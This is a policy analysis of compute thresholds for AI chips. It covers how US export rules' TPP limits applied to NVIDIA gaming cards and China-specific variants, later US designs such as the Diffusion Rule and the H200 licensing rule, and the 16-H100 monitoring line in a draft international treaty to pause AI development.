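The RTX 4090 has 512 tensor cores. At 8 bits, each core completes 256 multiply-accumulates per clock tick, which count as 512 operations. The card runs at 2.52 billion ticks per second, which gives 660.6 trillion dense operations per second across all the cores. Its TPP is therefore 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285, which is 10% over the limit.

That calculation uses the card's fastest mode, in which the chip keeps the running total of its multiplications at 16 bits. It can also keep the total at 32 bits, which is more accurate. Developers usually prefer 32 bits for training, but NVIDIA's gaming cards then run at half speed, and the same calculation gives only about 2,640. The definition requires the highest score, so the faster mode puts the RTX 4090 over the limit even though many training runs would not use it.

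The RTX 4090's density is about 8.7, also well above 5.92, but this makes no difference for a gaming card because a TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself. The card did not change between October 2022, when it was outside the rule, and November 2023, when the new version took effect. It came under the rule because BIS removed the bandwidth condition. The next generation of consumer hardware reached a fixed limit through gradual growth in performance.

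### The RTX 4090D and the versions of the RTX 5090

About ten weeks after BIS announced the new rule, NVIDIA introduced the RTX 4090D for China. It has the same clock speed as the RTX 4090 but 114 active processor blocks instead of 128, so its TPP is about 4,707. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* notes that NVIDIA also reduced the card's power draw. NVIDIA could release the card this quickly partly because turning off parts of an existing chip takes much less work than designing a new one. Games run somewhat slower on the RTX 4090D because the processor blocks also draw the graphics.

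NVIDIA was more selective with the next generation. Noorali (2025), in *Nvidia's new China-centric RTX 5090DD slated for August 2025 launch*, describes the RTX 5090D as having the full speed and memory of the RTX 5090, with limited AI performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* gives the specifications of the RTX 5090 and both Chinese versions. The TPP figures here assume that NVIDIA's "AI TOPS" are sparse 4-bit speeds:

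| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| Ordinary 32-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 104.8 | 104.8 | 104.8 |
| Advertised AI TOPS | 3,352 | 2,375 | 2,375 |
| TPP | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 1,792 | 1,344 |
| Launch price | $1,999 | $2,299 | $2,299 |

The RTX 5090D has 29% less AI computing performance than the RTX 5090 but the same ordinary graphics speed. It still depends on the exclusion for gaming cards, because its performance density is about 6.3 and a data-center chip with the same specifications would need a licence.

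The RTX 5090D then disappeared from Chinese shops within months. Overclock3D's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 Leaks* attributes this to new US restrictions on AI performance. The replacement, the V2, kept all 21,760 processing cores, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA launches RTX 5090 D V2 in China for 16,499 yuan*, and has the same AI TOPS as the older card. TechNode's *NVIDIA's special edition RTX 5090 DD for China to launch in August* (2025) had reported a prediction that it would have only 14,080 cores, a cut of up to 35%. NVIDIA cut only the memory. The 2023 formula can't explain this, because memory isn't part of TPP and the older card was already below 4,800.

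SlashGear lists memory bandwidth and power draw among the thresholds in US rules, but the 2023 regulation has neither. The memory limit probably comes from letters BIS sends to individual companies, which can require a licence for a product without a new published rule. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA in this way that the H20 needed a licence. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers it now needed a licence for chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The RTX 5090D is above that figure, and the RTX 5090D V2 is 4% below it.

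### What manufacturers do with a sharp limit

| Product for China | Specification NVIDIA changed | Limit | Product | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 67% |
| RTX 4090D | TPP | 4,800 | 4,707 | 98% |
| H20 | TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 99% |
| RTX 5090D | TPP | 4,800 | 4,750 | 99% |
| RTX 5090D V2 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,400 (reported) | 1,344 | 96% |

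Four of the five products come within 4% of the limit. This is legal, and to be expected when a card at 4,750 can go on sale immediately and one at 4,850 has to wait for a review. With a sharp limit, manufacturers know exactly what they may sell, which helps an industry that plans years ahead. But buyers will also get nearly the maximum of whatever is limited.

The limit did hold for TPP. The TPP of NVIDIA's fastest gaming card rose by 27% from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, but by less than 1% between their Chinese versions, the RTX 4090D and the first RTX 5090D. Memory bandwidth rose by about 78% in both pairs, from 1,008 gigabytes per second to 1,792. If the letters did impose a memory limit in 2025, they restricted a part of the product that the published rule had not.

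A fixed limit also widens the gap between the cards sold in China and the standard versions as each generation improves. The Chinese version of the flagship had a TPP 11% below the standard card's in 2023 and 29% below in 2025. If the standard card reached 9,600, the Chinese version would have about half its TPP.

### The effect on buyers and sellers

Gamers seem to have lost very little from the latest cut. Particle.news' *NVIDIA Launches RTX 5090 D V2 in China With Trimmed VRAM* reports tests by the Chinese site Expreview in which the V2 ran games within 1–2% of the first RTX 5090D but was up to 25% slower at AI and professional work, which is close to what a regulator would want. Both cards are versions for the Chinese market, so the tests don't show how either compares with the standard RTX 5090.

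The official price in China didn't fall with the specifications. Tax accounts for most of the gap between the Chinese price of $2,299 and the American price of $1,999, because Chinese list prices include a 13% value-added tax and American ones exclude sales tax. Pabia (2025), in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D v2 Launched in China for Same Price*, found that major Chinese retailers often charged more than the official price.

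TweakTown reports that one Hong Kong retailer listed the V2 at $700 to $1,400 less than the RTX 5090. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a local market for the RTX 5090 would suggest that cards were arriving despite the rules. The price gap gives a rough idea of how much some buyers would pay for 8 GB more memory and the AI speed that the V2 lacks. However, these are list prices from one shop, and we don't know how many cards it sold.

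NVIDIA kept a flagship product on sale in China for most of this period, but it had to make separate versions and withdraw one of them within months. SlashGear reports that neither the RTX 4090 nor the RTX 5090 is officially available in China. The notification route hasn't led to ordinary retail sales, whatever it allowed in principle.

### Should the rule cover gaming cards at all?

BIS argued in 2023 that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could train large AI systems on chips less powerful than the ones BIS worried about most. It also pointed to China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military, which makes it hard to know who will end up using a chip. The L40S supports BIS's case because it shows that the same silicon can go into a data-center card and a gaming card, so a rule that ignored every gaming card would rely heavily on how cards are labeled.

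A commenter on the 2022 rule objected that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it stopped companies from selling consumer technology worldwide. A better technical objection comes from the 2022 rule itself, in which BIS treated fast links between chips as essential to the danger. An RTX 4090 has about a tenth of the bandwidth that rule specified. The A800 and H800 showed that the limit of 600 gigabytes per second was too high, but not that links don't matter, so BIS could have lowered the limit instead of removing it. A limit of 300 gigabytes per second, for example, would have covered both chips but not the RTX 4090.

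BIS had a reason to prefer a simple rule, since each extra condition gives manufacturers another way to avoid the rule. But a gaming card with slow links gets the same score as a data-center chip with fast ones, and only the marketing test separates them.

### The rule in 2026

The main structure of the 2023 rule appears to be still in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* page gives text from November 2024 as current, and that text keeps the notification route for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. The bureau's guidance page, *License exceptions*, explains how to file a notification. CustomsMobile's *Part 740—License Exceptions*, an unofficial copy of the regulations checked in March 2026, still lists the exception. CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the licensing instructions still refers exporters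 to the notes under 3A090 to calculate TPP.

BIS has since changed other parts of the rule. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added a note aimed mainly at chip factories, which must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless there is evidence to the contrary. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected the licence requirement for 3A090 in February 2025, and a January 2026 rule changed how officials review applications for some data-center chips. None of these amendments raised the 4,800 level for gaming cards.

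With a TPP of 6,704, the RTX 5090 is therefore subject to the rule and eligible for the notification route. So are fast workstation cards, as long as the manufacturer hasn't designed or marketed them for data centers. NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell in workstation and server editions. It advertises 4,000 AI TOPS for the workstation edition, which gives a TPP of about 8,000 if the figure is again a sparse 4-bit speed. The server edition needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is above 4,800.

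The letters may make this distinction less useful. A chip that qualifies for the notification route still needs a licence if BIS requires one because of the chip's possible end use, such as in a Chinese supercomputer. If BIS used this power to set the reported memory limit, and the limit applies to NVIDIA's cards, an RTX 5090 needs a licence for China because its memory bandwidth is 1,792 gigabytes per second, even though the published rule requires only a notification.

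## US chip limits that were designed to move

BIS has kept the 4,800 level since 2022 and has never published a schedule for changing it. Three other designs appeared between January 2025 and January 2026, two in US government rules and one in a proposal by a senior member of Congress. Their limits change over time or apply to a total instead of a single chip. All three target data centers, as does a limit on rented computing power that BIS added in November 2026. They still matter for consumer hardware, because what a limit is tied to determines how soon ordinary machines reach it.

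| Design | What the limit follows | Who decides | How often | Which way it can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: countries | A fixed total in TPP | BIS | Once for 2025–2027 | Up to double, by agreement with Washington |
| Diffusion Rule: approved foreign companies | A timetable in TPP | BIS | At set dates until the end of 2027 | Up |
| Diffusion Rule: approved US companies | Shares of the company's own computing power | BIS | Automatic | With the company's total |
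| Rolling technical threshold | China's best chip in volume production, and the US total | BIS, from an intelligence assessment | Yearly | Up or down |
| January 2026 rule | Two American products and their past US sales | The President and BIS | Whenever they choose | Chip level up or down, volume only up |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States must not let AI move offshore and that the world's AI should run on "American rails".

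The rule sorted countries into tiers, much as the computer rules of the 1990s had. Eighteen allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Every other country got an allocation of 790 million TPP, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). BIS would presume approval of licences up to that total and refuse them beyond it. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security commitments could get up to twice that allocation.

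The allocation covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait until 2028 for more. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), chips below the control threshold, such as the H20, did not count toward the allocation. A country could therefore have imported as many H20s as it could afford.

Small orders didn't count either. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, puts the most a buyer could order without a licence at 1,699 H100-equivalents. This maximum applied to each calendar year, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, and a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s) required advance notice to BIS.

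Companies from the middle tier could also apply for approval as "validated end users", which meant meeting strict security requirements and satisfying four government departments. An approved company got its own allocation, separate from the host country's, and this allocation grew. Here are the main figures, with the number of GB300s that would fill each one:

| Allocation | TPP | H100-equivalents | GB300 chips |
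|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 |
| Country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,200 |
| Country with a government agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 26,300 |
| Approved company, end of 2025 | about 1.6 billion | 100,000 | 26,400 |
| Approved company, end of 2026 | about 4.3 billion | 270,000 | 71,300 |
| Approved company, end of 2027 | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 | 84,500 |

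CSIS calculated that if AI hardware kept doubling in performance every 1.9 years, the rate Epoch AI had estimated, the country allocation would cover only about 6,400 of the newest chips by 2027. The company allocations were set to rise by 170% during 2026 but by only 19% during 2027, their last year, while hardware performance would rise by about 44% a year at Epoch's rate. Measured in the newest chips, a company's allocation would therefore have shrunk by about 18% in 2027.

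Setting the limit in TPP made it tighter for buyers of the GB300, whose score includes 4-bit speed that few developers used for training. Measured by 8-bit speed, a country that filled its allocation with GB200s would have had about 49,900 H100-equivalents, compared with about 33,000 if it had bought GB300s.

American companies that won approval to build abroad faced percentage limits instead. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. These limits don't have to be revised when chips improve, because the company's total computing power grows too. But they also don't cap the total amount of computing power a country can host.

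### Objections to the allocations, and the rule's withdrawal

CSIS describes the rule's aim as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at training runs of 10^26 FLOP. The country allocation alone could not have guaranteed that, because about 49,900 H100s together could finish such a run in a little over three weeks at full 16-bit speed, or a few months at realistic speeds. The aim depended on the chips being spread over several owners, or on the rule's other conditions.

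Most of the criticism concerned the effect on friendly countries. Poland and the Baltic states were in the middle tier despite their support for US security policy. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most, since its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. It also warned that middle-tier countries might slowly build an AI industry that didn't depend on Washington. A common reply was that most AI data centers were in the United States and its closest allies anyway, so few countries would notice the caps. CSIS thought this badly understated the damage, and distinguished between telling countries they are unlikely to win and forbidding them to try.

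Rhodium Group objected that some of the caps defied market logic and risked becoming obsolete. IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, complained in *Computational Resource Control* that the method behind the country and company allocations was unclear. That is a serious gap in a limit meant to last several years, because nobody outside the government could work out what the next figure should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security left later figures open on purpose. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that three years of figures would give industry predictability, but that security needs, world politics and the AI industry were changing too much to set any beyond that.

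Some critics wanted to repair the rule. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended keeping limits of this kind for countries that could overtake the United States, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It also recommended making small purchases easy for everyone else.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. None of these reasons concerns how the caps were calculated. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* reports that the administration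 told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which did not appear for months. The caps never took effect, so there is no evidence of how buyers would have coped as the permitted number of chips fell.

### The rolling technical threshold

On 25 August 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objecting to any limit tied to American technology, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip or one with half the leading performance (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). He argued that American chips improve quickly, so a limit that follows them would let Chinese AI advance at the same pace.

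His "rolling technical threshold" would rise as Chinese chips improved. American companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best one China could make at a commercially relevant scale. BIS would define the threshold by TPP, performance density, the speed of links to other chips, and memory bandwidth, and would base it on a yearly intelligence assessment of at least medium confidence. The same threshold would apply to American chips that Chinese customers rented through the cloud.

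Moolenaar wrote that BIS already used all four measures to control AI chips, but under the published rule at the time, only TPP and density decided whether a chip needed a licence.

The letter also proposed a limit on quantity, so that China couldn't make up for slower chips by buying more of them. China's total computing power, including that of chips it made itself, would stay at or below 10% of the American total.

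The letter gives no figure for the threshold, but one can estimate it from China's leading AI chip at the time, Huawei's Ascend 910C. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) converts forecasts of Huawei's production into H200s at a ratio that implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C. A threshold at that level would have been two and a half times the 4,800 limit and far above the RTX 5090's 6,704. Judged by TPP, Moolenaar's proposal was stricter than later policy for data-center chips but looser than existing policy for gaming cards.

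It resembles one half of the lower bound of controllability that Goodman and colleagues defined in 1995, the fastest computer a country of concern can already get domestically. It omits the other half, which covers hardware too common to track. If Chinese chips stopped improving, gaming cards would eventually pass the threshold, and BIS would have to control products anyone can buy in a shop.

The two limits in the letter would also partly work against each other. A better Chinese chip would raise the threshold, but China's own production would use up more of the 10%, leaving less room for imports. At first, there may have been no room for imports. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate, from a study of AI supercomputers, that in early 2025 the United States had 74.4% of the world's computing power and countries other than China had another 11.5%. That leaves about 14% for China, or 19% of the American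 total. If the American total tripled every year, as CNAS says it roughly has, and China's did not grow, China would drop below 10% in about seven months.

The yearly assessment would be hard to get right. CNAS found one forecast of 300,000 Huawei 910Cs for 2026 and another of 600,000 plus 100,000 of a newer model. The score also doesn't measure how well a chip works in practice. Moolenaar himself cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips and failed because of persistent technical problems. On that evidence, an NVIDIA chip with the same four specifications as the 910C would be much more than a marginal improvement.

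Moolenaar expected that selling China chips slightly better than its own would keep it dependent on American hardware. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, doubt that sales can do this. They were writing about the H200, but the point applies here too. Beijing reportedly approves some purchases of foreign chips only if the buyer also buys Chinese ones, so that imports cover a shortage while domestic production grows.

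### The January 2026 rule

The administration then did roughly what Moolenaar had argued against. On 8 December 2025, according to JD Supra, President Trump announced that China could buy NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into regulation. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with both a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

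BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples but doesn't explain how it arrived at either number. The specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* make it fairly obvious:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 |

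The H200 has the same TPP score as the H100; the usual figure of 15,840 comes from rounding the speed to 990 TFLOP/s. After the 2023 rule, manufacturers adjusted their products to fit just under the limit. This time, BIS adjusted the TPP limit to fit the MI325X, setting it 1% above that chip's score.

The 4,800 level still determines which chips need a licence or a notification, while the new level determines how willing BIS is to grant a licence. The change probably matters little for gaming cards, because BIS already considered them case by case. But the definition of memory bandwidth explicitly includes the GDDR memory in graphics cards, so a future gaming card could exceed the new level through its memory bandwidth as well as its arithmetic speed.

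The rule doesn't say how the next change will be made or set a date for a review, although Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in the press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). CNAS calls the rule a statement of current policy rather than a hard constraint, because the administration can change it at any time or approve exports above the threshold. US law let BIS issue the rule without asking for comments first, and it took effect the day it was published. When presidents raised the notification level for computers in the 1990s, they had to report to Congress and wait 180 days.

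### The volume cap

An exporter must also show that the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau will be no more than half the total shipped to American customers, counting from when the product first went on sale in the United States. According to the rule's summary, only chips already on the American market in January 2026 qualify.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* points out that the cap effectively excludes products made only for China. The cap is half of a product's American sales, so a manufacturer can't use this route for a chip with no American sales, like the H20.

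CNAS estimated that the cap would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s, based on NVIDIA having sold about two million, perhaps 85% of them to American customers. Including the MI325X, the total is about 890,000 H200-equivalents. That is more than twice what CNAS expected China to produce in 2026, and about 18 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Switzerland over three years. If BIS licensed every chip below the new level, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million.

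This cap can only rise, because it is based on cumulative sales and does not subtract chips that American owners retire. But the allowance for the H200 has almost stopped growing, since American buyers have moved on to newer products. CNAS concedes that the American lead will widen if American computing power keeps tripling each year while exports to China stay fixed. It sees a greater risk that officials will set a similar cap for a newer generation of chips, which would create a new and larger allowance.

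CNAS considers the other conditions almost unenforceable. Exporters must certify that production for China doesn't take factory capacity from American customers, but the H200 uses the same manufacturing process as NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, and the main factory was already far short of demand. Later events support this objection. IFP reports that NVIDIA had made about 250,000 new H200s for China by early March 2026, when it halted production to wait for Beijing's import approval and used the freed capacity to make its next generation of chips for American customers. Resuming H200 production would presumably take that capacity away. The same report proposes a way for officials to test for such diversion before they approve an export.

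Case-by-case review also gives individual officials a lot of influence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

BIS defends the sales by saying they strengthen the American technology industry under controlled conditions. Tang and Tran reply that the government hasn't settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it develops. Until it does, any method for moving the limit seems to lack a clear goal. For example, capping capability would call for a fixed total, while slowing growth could let the total rise on a timetable.

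### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Both rules limit where chips can go, but a Chinese company can also rent chips in a data center abroad, a loophole Moolenaar had pointed out in his letter. The House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring such rentals under export-control law. BIS then acted through its existing rules. On 16 November 2026 it released an interim rule, which the Commerce Department presented as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around current restrictions, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

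Under the new limit, exporters need a licence to ship covered chips to any data center that will give companies from China, Russia or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centers count together. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* adds that the restriction on rentals doesn't cover the commercial recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS announced the withdrawal.

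The United States again has a limit on total computing power, but it is far smaller and applies to customers instead of countries. Renters can try to stay under it by splitting their work among unconnected data centers. Before the rule appeared, experts whom Tang and Tran consulted warned that if a job can be split ten ways, the threshold may have to be ten times lower to catch it, which would bring many more harmless users under scrutiny.

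Press accounts of the rule mention no timetable for changing the 12 million figure. It corresponds to about 760 H100s today, or 200 GB300s.

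## The 16-H100 line in a draft agreement to halt AI development

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets a line at 16 H100-equivalents, 47 times lower than the US limit on rented computing power. The line applies to anyone in a member country who owns AI chips, because the treaty is meant to ensure that every set of chips large enough to train a dangerous AI system is monitored. This puts the line much closer to consumer hardware than any limit written for data centers.

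### What the line covers

A set of chips above the line, 253,440 TPP, is a "covered chip cluster". A later version of the text puts the line at 253,184 TPP because it doesn't round up the H100's speed. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the machines that contain them exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network.

Two standard H100 servers with eight chips each are exactly at the line without exceeding it, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it. The paper's other examples of hardware over the line include NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 NVL72 cabinet and every supercomputer.

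Governments would have 120 days to find all covered clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would register the type, number and location of the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would continuously monitor what the chips were doing. A broken chip would still count until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction.

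Owners could keep smaller sets where they are, without monitoring, as long as they don't combine them, rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. The draft has no intermediate category, such as the notification route in the US export rule. Someone with sixteen H100s in an office would have to send them all to a monitored facility after adding a seventeenth.

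### Why sixteen

The line supports a separate set of limits on the size of training runs. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. The ban would start at 10^23 for further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. These limits are strict by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

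Since nobody would monitor the smaller sets, the authors wanted a size at which an illegal run would take too long to be practical. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and 50% utilization, meaning that the chips achieve half their peak speed:

16 × 1,980 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP take about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 take a hundred times as long, or two years. The same calculation for the other sizes that people have proposed gives:

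| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 10^23 FLOP (ban on further training of old models) | 10^24 FLOP (ban on all training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months |

The paper claims only that a two-year run would be "somewhat impractical". The 16-H100 line gives less protection against further training of existing models, since sixteen H100s would reach the limit on such training in 73 days.

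Training time is a reason to set the line low, but two other considerations favour a higher one. The first is that a higher line affects fewer ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals owned that many. Nobody would accidentally exceed the limit by owning a few old games consoles.

The authors chose the 16-H100 line partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. They think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, so 16 is already in the difficult range. Governments could start with the largest data centers and work down, but this would give countries more time to hide chips.

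Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and say the limit may have to fall to 8 H100s, which would still exempt a single eight-chip H100 server.

### The case for 64, and the case for eight

An online commenter on the proposal thought 16 was too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, each performing 10^15 operations per second at 50% utilization, would need 1,981 years for a run of that size, far longer than the ban is likely to last. The commenter argued that the largest runs had not caused a catastrophe, so a limit could safely allow more than 16 H100s.

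The commenter proposed a limit at which an undeclared set of chips would need about 50 years to match the best existing models. To be cautious, the calculation assumes algorithms ten times as efficient, which reduces the 1,981 years to 198. Reducing that to about 50 years takes four times as many chips, or 64 instead of 16.

A co-author replied that the two sides were measuring against different training runs. The treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the commenter's figure, and this explains most of the disagreement. The co-author also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100. With that assumption, the commenter's method gives 32 chips instead of 64.

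The reply is correct under the treaty's own limits, because 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. But it doesn't address the commenter's real question, which was whether 10^24 is the right ceiling. The paper sets the ceiling so far below the largest runs because algorithms improve. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in less than six years, and the commenter's tenfold allowance would run out in about two. The treaty therefore also bans research that makes AI training much more efficient. A limit of 64 H100s might be safe enough if that ban worked well, but even 16 would soon be too high if it failed.

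In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI, suggest starting international monitoring at a lower number of chips, above eight of the most advanced of 2024. Tying the number to a year prevents the limit from growing as chips improve, but leaves it somewhat unclear which chip they mean. Eight H200s, the best chips in wide use that year, have the same arithmetic speed as eight H100s. NVIDIA also introduced its Blackwell generation in 2024, and eight of those chips equal about 20 H100s. The book's limit could therefore be half the draft agreement's 16 or somewhat above it.

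### Fewer chips at the line

An owner needs fewer chips to exceed the line with each new generation. The figures for the B200 and B300 are for the versions in NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems:

| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Most chips allowed undeclared | Chips needed to exceed the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 1.0 | 16 | 17 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 6 | 7 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 4 | 5 |

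A university department with two H100 servers would be exempt. If it replaced them with one server containing eight B200s, it would have about 20 H100-equivalents and would have to hand the server over to a monitored facility.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025, or about 62% growth a year. Starting from the H100 in 2022, this trend gives a chip about seven times as fast in 2026, so three chips would exceed the line. If NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, is on the trend and also has the B300's extra 4-bit speed, which raises its TPP by half, two chips would be enough.

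Four doublings from the H100 take 5.7 years, so a single chip would exceed the line around the end of 2027. Starting from the B300's TPP instead gives 2028.

Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that popular estimates of NVIDIA's progress are nearly twice as high as their own because the popular estimates compare the 16-bit speeds of old chips with the 4-bit speeds of new ones. TPP avoids most of this problem but still includes the B300's extra 4-bit speed. Measured by 16-bit speed alone, an owner would need seven B300s to exceed the line, the same number as with B200s.

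The falling number of chips weakens two of the paper's arguments. One is about enforcement. Inspectors would struggle to find seventeen H100s in three servers, and two or three chips in a single server would be even harder to find.

Hardware at the line also gets cheaper. According to the same study, prices of NVIDIA's data-center chips doubled only about every five years, so the price of a given speed halved roughly every two years. On that trend, hardware at the line would cost about $250,000 in mid-2027 and $125,000 in mid-2029. The best chips rose in price almost twice as fast as the average, so the cost of reaching the line with them might fall more slowly. Even $125,000 is a lot for a hobbyist, but a small company could easily afford it.

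The treaty would slow this process if it came into force, because it restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of manufacturing them. The paper also says the restrictions could extend to consumer hardware that is good at training AI. If those restrictions worked, the best chips would improve little after the treaty took effect, so most of the erosion would happen before then, while governments were still deciding whether to sign. If governments had signed in 2025, an owner could have kept four of the newest chips without declaring them, but by 2028 that number may be zero.

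### The memory limit

On 9 April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second limit. A set of chips is now also covered if its total "accelerator memory" exceeds 1,280 GB, sixteen times the 80 GB of an H100. This is meant to make it harder to evade the treaty by spreading prohibited training over many small, undeclared sets of chips.

The new memory limit changes nothing for the H100 and the B300. A B300 has 288 GB, so five exceed the memory limit, just as five exceed the speed limit. But the new limit makes a large difference for chips with a lot of memory for their speed, such as NVIDIA's H20. It takes 108 H20s to exceed the speed limit of 253,440 TPP, but only 14 to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 GB.

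Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory size and bandwidth of NVIDIA's data-center chips doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while their 16-bit speed grew more than twice as fast. A limit in gigabytes would therefore have lasted longer over the past two decades than one in FLOP/s. That may not hold in future, since the B300 came only three years after the H100 and has 3.6 times its memory.

MIRI explains the change in terms of high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards, laptops and most workstations don't have. But the definition refers to accelerator memory, which could include the GDDR memory of a gaming card or the unified memory of a laptop. Under this broader reading, machines with large unified memory would reach 1,280 GB long before they reached the speed of sixteen H100s.

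### How the line can change

The treaty would create an international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, to run inspections and keep the technical definitions up to date. It could propose a new value for the line, which either the United States or China could veto. Urgent changes would last thirty days. Both governments would have to agree to any change to the treaty's main articles. All members would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working.

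This is much faster than the 180-day wait for a new notification level under the American computer rules of the 1990s. But the draft only sets out a procedure for changing the line, with no timetable and no formula that ties the line to the speed of new hardware. The main evidence it provides for is tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would help the technical body decide whether the limits were still safe. These tests could show that 16 H100s had become too high a limit, but not that the limit had begun to cover people's home computers.

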